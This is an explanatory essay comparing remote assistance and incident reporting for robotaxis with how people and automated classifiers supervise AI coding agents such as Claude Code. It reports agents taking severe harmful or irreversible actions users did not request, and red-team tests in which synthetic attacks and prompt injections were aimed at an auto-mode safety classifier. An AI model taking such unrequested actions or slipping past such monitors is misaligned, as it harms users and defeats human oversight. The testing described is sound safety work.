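*Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that Tesla started its Cybercab service on 3 September with dozens of cars. Tesla announced the same day that its fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. The fleet had driven more than 60% of those miles in the previous six weeks. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a safety driver couldn't take over, but a monitor with a stop button could still ride in it.

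The company took these steps in a reasonable order, from a monitor in the car to one in a vehicle nearby, then to a few cars with neither, and then to the whole city. But the evidence behind each decision is missing, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars had passed a test or the company had simply decided it was time.

### From approving to watching

Coding agents began with closer supervision than any robotaxi. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. The agent waits for an answer, so the user has time to decide, unlike the driver in Tempe. But users get no three-week course, nobody checks whether they read the prompts, and they want the task finished.

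Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents, using millions of interactions from Claude Code and from customers' own agents. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of Claude Code sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking for approval. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work typically lasting about 45 seconds), compared with about 5% for new users.

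Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since a user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction anyway. Because manual approval was the default, some of the rise in auto-approval may just be due to users discovering the setting.

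The figures compare users with different levels of experience, so the differences may partly reflect the kinds of people in each group. The auto-approval data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The study also covers only one company's models, and the Claude Code results mostly concern programming, where people can test the output before they use it.

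More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and only 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have to be watching at the right moment, because an agent can delete a folder well before a 45-second turn ends.

### Making automated review the default

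On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. At first, customers on Enterprise plans could still choose whether to use auto mode.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that manual approval had become a habit. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so without automated review, many people would have had no review.

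The most direct comparison came from a study of 1,053 paid testers. While each tester worked on a coding task in a specially built environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command did no damage. They refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

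People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is close to what the NTSB described in Tempe, but here the misses were counted.

The results also suggest that a person adds little to auto mode's classifier. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937. That refusal rate was about 5%, compared with about 15% for the commands the classifier blocked, so the testers' errors weren't independent of the classifier's.

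The testers had less at stake than a developer working on their own code, so the study may underestimate how carefully people check when they would have to fix any mistakes themselves. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%, so the 89% needs to be read alongside the 0.4% of ordinary actions that the classifier wrongly blocked in Anthropic's earlier test.

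Other, weaker evidence points the same way. It comes from real sessions in May and June that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model rather than a person graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

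Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so almost all of the protection came from the models themselves.

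Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent, hired the outside testers and promotes auto mode partly because business users who adopted it produced about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that it would remain even if the study were considerably biased, but Anthropic's interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the study with developers working on their own projects. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, although the published figures are only for Claude Code.

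Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour but points out that automated review still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That is about one-eighth as many as the testers let through, so if people respond by letting their agents take eight times as many actions, they will end up with about as many harmful ones as before. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

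### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate of 97% sounds like proof that users weren't paying attention, but it isn't. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful, and the user approves 970. Two very different users could produce that number:

| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 25 of 995 | 30 of 995 |
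| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A perfect reviewer, who refused only the five harmful requests, would have an even higher approval rate, 99.5%. The 39% rejection rate for plans has the same weakness, since it may show that people read plans carefully or just that they often prefer a different approach.

The missing measurement is the catch rate, the share of harmful requests refused. It has to come with the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests refused. In ordinary use nobody knows how many requests were harmful, because those that were approved may never be discovered. A developer can measure the catch rate by planting harmful requests, as the study of paid testers did. At that study's rates, users would catch fewer than one of the five harmful requests on average, and auto mode would catch between four and five. So the planted commands are the main evidence for changing the default,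 and the 97% adds little.

### Measuring the supervisor before removing one

Planted errors can also help a company decide when supervision may end. Suppose reviewers stop two harmful actions in every 10,000. If they catch 90% of planted errors, the agent is probably attempting just over two. If they catch only 14%, it is probably attempting about 14, and 12 of them are getting through. The log shows two stops in both cases, but the second agent is far less ready to work alone. The estimate assumes that real errors are about as easy to notice as planted ones, so the planted errors have to include subtle ones.

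Testing whether a supervisor is paying attention is easier with software than with cars. No company can steer a car at a pedestrian to test its safety driver, so Uber used its dummies only on a closed course. The gaze camera that Uber added measures only where the driver is looking. A software developer can change the text of a prompt without running the command, so the test carries almost no risk.

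The accounting firm whose agent pays invoices could decide in advance when to stop requiring a clerk to approve each payment. It might require approval until the agent's estimated error rate over several thousand invoices, corrected for errors the clerk misses, is below the clerks' own. Every week it would slip in a few forged requests that can't move any money. If the clerk began to approve them, extending the stage wouldn't help, and the firm would need to cut the number of prompts, rotate the work or add an automated check.

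Passing would justify removing approval only for the kind of payment the firm had tested. If the firm switched to a new model, the clerk would go back to approving payments until the firm had new results. The firm would also need to test the automated reviewer with planted errors, because although it doesn't get tired, it can miss the same errors as the agent.

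## Giving remote help and stopping safely

A driverless car has no supervisor aboard, but its company employs people to help it remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies asking what these people do. Their replies are the fullest public account of remote help so far.

### A request for help, step by step

In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps control and a person only advises it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares this to a dispatcher advising a human driver. A truck follows a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

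The driving software requests remote help when it can't confidently interpret something, such as an unusual road closure. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before they send a request. Waymo's cars also send requests when the software could proceed by itself, so they may keep driving while they wait.

The car then sends a question, often with a proposed plan. At Waymo, the question goes to an available worker certified for that type of request. Zoox's workers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the car is about to do. The worker may confirm a fact, approve the plan or suggest another route. For example, if traffic blocks a pick-up area, a Motional worker might suggest two lane changes in a row to get round it.

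Finally, the car checks the answer against its surroundings, which may have changed in the meantime. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it, then went ahead when the road was clear. The exchange takes seconds on average. The worker then moves on to the next request from any car, and nobody watches the first car between its requests.

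Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help themselves before a person answers, so it matters little if nobody answers one of these. But some requests hold the car in place until an answer arrives, and the person answering is then part of the driving even without touching the controls. A count that combines both kinds of request is a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people.

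### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla also lets remote staff drive its cars. In its letter to Markey, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. The operator is supposed to try smaller steps first, such as rebooting a system or nudging the car a short distance.

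The speed limit matters because the video and the operator's commands both arrive late. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the car. The car travels about 7 metres before it starts to brake at 10 miles per hour, compared with about 1.4 metres at 2 miles per hour. These delays are illustrative, because Tesla didn't disclose its own.

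Low speed hasn't prevented every collision. In Houston, a Tesla stopped on a dead-end residential road, and a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that this was the first crash filing in which Tesla listed the driver as remote. Remote staff had also intervened in incidents in July 2025 and January 2026. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the federal crash reports available in November, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. That count doesn't show that the operators caused the crashes, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many times they moved a car without a collision.

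Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a similar tool. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

### What the companies told Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares replies from seven companies. None disclosed how often people help its vehicles. Some also withheld their transmission delays, and the published averages range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way.

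| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case | Can staff drive remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Not given | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Not given | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
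| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | No |

The report cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has found a comparable limit for remote assistance. Delay probably matters much less for assistance. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres during the extra tenth of a second of delay with Waymo's overseas staff, and more than 130 metres while a person takes ten seconds to read a question and answer it. A car that is still moving has to be able to drive safely for that long without the answer, wherever the staff are.

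The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often they give remote help. Waymo called the frequency a trade secret and said the raw number isn't material to how well its cars drive, adding that requests per mile have fallen over time. May Mobility argued that companies count remote help sessions differently, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information.

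Motional came closest to showing whether its cars need less remote help. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The company attributes the drop to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. But the total number of interactions is unknown, so these percentages can't establish whether the cars need less help overall.

Raw counts are hard to compare, as May Mobility says, which is a reason to adopt a common definition. The companies could all report how many times per thousand miles a vehicle had to wait for a person's answer before it could continue, and how long it waited. Publishing these numbers would disclose little about how the software works.

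Markey also criticised Waymo for employing about half of its remote staff in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them in the road rules where its cars drive and leaves complex emergencies to a team in the US. The best-documented case of remote staff giving a wrong answer involved an office in the US.

### A wrong answer in Austin

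On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

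A Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and another vehicle followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had issued a recall the month before over cars passing school buses.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows a gap in that assurance. A car can reject a route through a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. The Austin car asked its question because it was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. The safeguard fails when the car relies on the worker for the missing fact.

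The question's wording may have made a mistake more likely because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active. "No" could mean either that it's some other vehicle or that its lights are off. Two separate questions would have produced a more useful answer. Waymo could also require a second person to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, since waiting another half-minute does far less harm than hitting a child.

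The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the worker answered wrongly. Markey's report raises a slow connection and the lack of an American licence as possible causes. The worker's location makes the licence explanation less likely, and an ordinary transmission delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter when the bus was stationary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB can then recommend changes but can't order them.

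### Forty-three cars for each worker

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per worker, so the workers can attend to only about 2% of the fleet at once, and the cars do most of their driving without help.

This many workers can be more than enough on a normal day but far too few in an emergency. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, so 70 workers can give 140 answers a minute. If every car needed one answer an hour, the workers would be busy only about 36% of the time. But if 1,500 cars requested help at once, the last would wait about 11 minutes (1,500 ÷ 140). The numbers of requests and the 30-second answer time are illustrative, since Waymo publishes neither.

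Waymo would need 750 workers to answer all 1,500 cars within a minute, and most of those workers would be idle on other days. Spending 15 seconds on each car would halve the wait but leave workers less time to notice a bus's stop arm. Waymo judges its workers on both correctness and handling time, so they already face this trade-off.

The 70 workers cover every city, and each can answer only the types of question they are certified for, so the real capacity is smaller than their number suggests. If only 20 could answer questions about traffic lights, the last of the 1,500 cars would wait more than half an hour.

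### The queue during the San Francisco blackout

The December 2025 blackout tested this. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, under the state's definition, a car couldn't proceed without outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, so SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars.

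Some of these stops were away from dark traffic lights, and some were due to ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. It did not in at most about 64 cases, which fits the city's count of 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. In one outage, some signals were out from noon, and the cars had little trouble until about 5 pm, when requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

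Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually handle them. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) supports this view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. With a much larger fleet, the same precaution helped block the streets.

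Staged release is supposed to catch this kind of problem. A company can create a danger by widening its service even if its software stays the same, because a procedure that suits 100 cars may fail with 800. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an earlier warning. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

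An outside audit in 2025 hadn't prevented the failure either. The certification company TÜV SÜD had confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice. Waymo's description of the audit covers training, daily operations and the distinction between advising and driving, but it doesn't mention a test with hundreds of requests at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so its cars need fewer confirmations there. Marking the region is a better remedy than hiring hundreds more workers, because the cars were all sending much the same request and one person could answer it for the whole area.

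Regulators may want to know whether enough remote workers are on duty. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings said the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote workers to vehicles or to say when it would have more capacity.

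### When stopping is itself a hazard

If no answer comes, the vehicle is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which it can wait. Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if remote staff don't respond. When Motional's cars lose their connection, they move to a safe position or stay in one. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

Markey's report points out that all of this assumes the car can reach a safe place unaided. That is often reasonable, because a car that can't identify an object ahead may still be able to park behind it. But if a car is stuck in the middle of a junction and can't tell who has priority, it may have to work that out to reach the kerb.

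A stop also affects other people on the road, and people can die if it happens in front of a fire station. During the blackout, an ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and came upon a disabled Waymo. City staff called the company at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when its field team would arrive. A Waymo also blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher called to have the car moved and was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

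The surge in requests had slowed the hotline as well. Dispatchers called it 31 times that day and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The people who most needed a car moved therefore had to wait while the cars were also waiting for help. An emergency line needs dedicated staff so that a surge in other requests doesn't slow it down.

Suspending rides didn't clear the streets at once. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to move them in a particular order. A remote assistance system that treats each car separately can't easily coordinate those moves.

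A fleet therefore needs its own minimal risk condition, because 50 stopped cars can close a district, though one car waiting in a quiet lane may be safe. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block rescuers after an earthquake. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. A company could run such an exercise before each expansion by simulating a surge in requests and a loss of connection.

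### How often software agents stop to ask

A software agent that needs help usually asks its user. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* lists the coding agent's main controls: it can ask for clarification, and the user can pause or stop it at any time. A request for clarification differs from a permission prompt because the agent needs information rather than consent.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Anthropic's figures as reported by Cosmic, a software company.

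In 35% of these stops, Claude Code offered a choice between approaches. In 21% it asked for diagnostic information or test results, in 13% it needed to clarify a vague request, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. So most of the stops seem to be about doing the job well, and few resemble a car's request for confirmation at a dark traffic signal.

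Asking more often on hard tasks is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often the agent asks. It would be more useful to measure how many harmful mistakes happened after the agent asked a question and how many happened without one, because an agent that misunderstands a request but is completely confident won't ask about it.

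Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, but the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls would take nearly one irreversible action on average. These are rough estimates because Claude classified the calls with limited context.

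### Work that can't stop halfway

For many tasks, an agent can stop safely by doing nothing. If it's drafting a report, the unfinished draft can wait. Developers can extend this to riskier tasks with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the work that a user can restore. They can also replace an irreversible action with a reversible one, for instance by having the agent put an email in the drafts folder or move a file to the bin.

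Restoring a checkpoint, like a rollback, won't cancel a bank transfer. If the restored records no longer show that the payment went out, the agent could pay again.

Other tasks are dangerous to leave half done. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that a shop's website uses to reach its database. If it cancels the old password and then stops to ask a question before installing the new one, the website is offline until somebody answers. Pausing is usually cautious, but here it causes harm, as it does when a car stops in a junction.

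One solution is a database transaction, in which a group of changes either all take effect or all fail. The agent can prepare everything, ask its questions, and then make the changes in one step. A single transaction usually can't cover work that spans several systems, so the agent needs to put the steps in a safe order. With the password, it could install the new one alongside the old, check that the website still runs, and only then cancel the old one. It could stop after any of those steps without taking the shop offline.

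The best time to ask for help is therefore before the risky part begins. Before the agent starts, the developer or user should know where it can stop safely and what it should do if it fails between two of those points. If there is no safe place to stop, somebody should be available until the job is finished.

### Remote help for agents

The structure of a remote assistance request would also work well for software agents. The agent would ask a specific question, continue only with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and check that the situation hasn't changed before acting on the reply. May Mobility's system rejects expired commands, and an agent needs the same rule. For example, a user's approval of a purchase at £200 on Friday doesn't cover a price of £300 on Monday.

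This works only if the person answering has enough time. A clerk might look after 20 agents, each of which works for ten minutes and then needs an answer that takes the clerk a minute. The clerk can give 60 answers an hour, or three per agent, so each agent works for half the hour and waits for the rest. The clerk will be tempted to answer faster by reading less. Zoox has a better response to overload. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can put fewer robotaxis into service. A firm could likewise limit how many agents run at once, and run them overnight only on tasks that can wait until morning.

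The person also needs information that the agent doesn't have. If an invoice gives a new bank account for an old supplier, the accounting firm's agent might ask the clerk whether the account is genuine. The clerk can't tell from the invoice alone, and a wrong "yes" would send the money to a forger, much as a wrong "No" sent the car past the bus. The request should show both account numbers and where the change came from, and the clerk should phone the supplier on a number already on file. If nobody can check, the agent should hold the payment.

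Many agents may also need the same answer at once, for example when a bank's website goes down and thousands of payments stall. A developer could copy Waymo's regional setting and tell every affected agent how to handle the outage. But an error in that answer would reach all of them, so a second person should check it first, and the developer should be able to withdraw it quickly.

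## Reporting interventions and incidents

None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey disclosed how often people help their vehicles remotely. California used to require companies to publish a similar number for their test cars, the count of disengagements, but dropped the requirement in 2026 for reasons that also apply to software agents.

### What the disengagement reports counted

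Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a switch to human driving counted as a disengagement, and had to be reported, only if the technology had failed or safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Every company with a testing permit filed a report once a year. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended the automated driving. It also listed each car's autonomous miles for every month.

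California's disengagement reports covered only testing. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) confirms that companies didn't have to report disengagements under deployment permits, so the reports left out commercial robotaxi service.

In practice each company decided what to count, as The Robot Report noted. A driver who takes over near a pedestrian may have prevented a collision or just been nervous. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* explains that companies tell their drivers to take over if they have any concern, and that often nothing was wrong. A company could replay the moment in simulation and report only cases where the car would have hit something, but that would leave out near misses, such as a car that would have missed the pedestrian by a few centimetres.

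### The yearly ranking

Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the results. *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, an early article by Harris, treated every disengagement as a failure and calculated that a car had failed about every three hours. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo, 12,221 for Cruise, about 1,700 for Zoox and 118 for Apple. Tesla had a perfect score by this measure because it reported one 12-mile trip with no disengagements.

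Companies cited disengagement rates when it suited them. Waymo (2019) publicised a 50% drop in its rate, to one disengagement per 11,017 miles. A year later it complained that the metric gave no "relevant insights" into what its system could do. Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, wrote in January 2020 that it was a "myth" that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. About a year later, according to The Robot Report, Cruise advertised an average of 28,520 miles between reportable disengagements.

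Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*. A company could improve its intervention rate by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. If a company started testing in the rain, its rate would probably get worse even if its software was improving. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, worried that the ranking put pressure on safety drivers, who might hesitate to take over. This is the most serious objection, because hesitating puts people at risk.

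Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's complaints seemed disingenuous because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog still ranked companies by miles per disengagement. From the reports for the year to November 2025, it calculated 60,682 miles for Zoox, 19,234 for Waymo and 646 for Nuro, and it used Nuro's result to criticise a planned robotaxi service. Zoox had 20 disengagements and Waymo had 174, enough that chance probably doesn't explain the threefold gap between their rates, but different streets, instructions to drivers and counting rules could.

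### How the measure punished caution

Suppose two firms test identical systems, and each system fails 10 times in 100,000 miles. One firm's drivers also take control 90 times as a precaution, and the firm reports those interventions too.

| | Cautious drivers | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 90 | 0 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 10,000 |
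| Miles per failure | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The cautious firm looks ten times worse. Its managers could make it look better without changing any software, by telling drivers to wait to intervene until they were sure the car was making a mistake. The drivers would then have less time to prevent a crash.

### What California requires now

The California DMV removed disengagement reporting from the rules it adopted in April 2026 because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had lobbied for the measure of system failures that replaced it. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines that measure and several others for test vehicles:

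| Measure | What a company reports |
|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, if the test driver takes over because of it |
| Immobilised vehicle | A driverless vehicle that stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 m/s (about 7 mph) or more, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher |
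| Collision | Any crash in California that requires a federal report |
| Miles travelled | Each vehicle's miles in autonomous mode |

Companies file most of these monthly for testing. Commercial services file quarterly and don't report hard braking.

Both firms in the example would now report 10 failures in 100,000 miles. They also have to report every failure regardless of what a simulation predicts, so near misses count. But a firm could manipulate the new measure in a different way. If it labelled five of its 10 failures as precautions, its record would improve from 10,000 to 20,000 miles per failure. Outsiders couldn't check those labels, because precautionary takeovers no longer appear in any report.

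The word "malfunction" is also open to dispute. Uber's car in Tempe detected the woman but misclassified her, and a company might argue that nothing in such a car had broken. The department could respond that the definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

The reporting gap is wider for commercial robotaxis. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, a company reports a system failure when a person in the vehicle takes over, but a driverless robotaxi has nobody to do that. The state may learn of a robotaxi's mistakes only if the car gets stuck, crashes or breaks a traffic law in front of a police officer.

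The definition of getting stuck excludes stops after which the car drives on by itself. Waymo would therefore probably have had to report only about 60 of its cars' 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout. The form does include questions about whether a vehicle blocked emergency crews and whether several vehicles got stuck within 50 metres of each other, both of which happened that night.

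Hard-braking reports may reveal problems that cause no crash. The company has to state what the car was braking for, and one option is "no recognized object". This would help the state find phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models by May 2022. However, the 35 mph minimum excludes many city streets.

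Companies write all these reports themselves, but the rules also provide for notices written by police. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. If there was no traffic stop, the officer also sends the department a copy.

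### Federal crash reports

Companies also report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, describes the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation (IIHS (2026)). The current version, the third amendment, took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation.

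The order covers automated driving systems, like Waymo's, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human driver remains responsible. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it, as NHTSA explains. The deadline depends on the type of system and the severity:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | 5 days | 5 days |
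| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only lesser damage, above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |

The five-day period starts when the company learns of the crash. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the amendment had dropped driver-assistance crashes in which the only listed result was a tow. It wanted the Transportation Department to address underreporting instead. Underreporting is a particular problem with privately owned cars because the manufacturer may never hear about a crash.

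A 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists other changes. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report if they had no crashes, and when several companies are involved in a crash, they don't all have to report it unless they have different information. This reduces paperwork but gives NHTSA fewer chances to compare two accounts of the same crash.

Consumer Reports (2026) submitted comments in May on NHTSA's plan to extend and modify the order. If NHTSA rescinds the order, California will still require companies to send the state the reports specified in the June 2025 version.

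A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report from the public: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. Outsiders would most need these details to judge whether the company had expanded its service too soon. California requires the full report, so its officials can read what the company has redacted from the federal data.

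The order also doesn't collect mileage. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a fifth of the crash rate of one with 10 crashes in a million miles, but the federal data list ten times as many crashes for it. California's new mileage reports should fill this gap within the state. Elsewhere, calculating a crash rate still depends on what each company chooses to publish.

### What Cruise left out

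On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injured her.

Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA and the California DMV the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, found that the staff had planned to play the full video instead of describing what happened. A poor internet connection interfered with the video, and nobody told the officials about the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from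 another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It gave two main reasons: the cars weren't safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The financial penalties came later:

- $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission
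- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for failing to report the crash fully
- $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report

These fines add up to about $2.1 million. General Motors, Cruise's owner, had spent more than $10 billion on the business, so the fines alone were a weak deterrent, and losing the permits did far more damage.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and didn't find that staff had set out to deceive the officials at those meetings. Even if nobody intended to deceive them, the reporting system failed because Cruise controlled what each agency learned. Two agencies were able to correct this because they compared what they knew and one of them could take Cruise's cars off the road.

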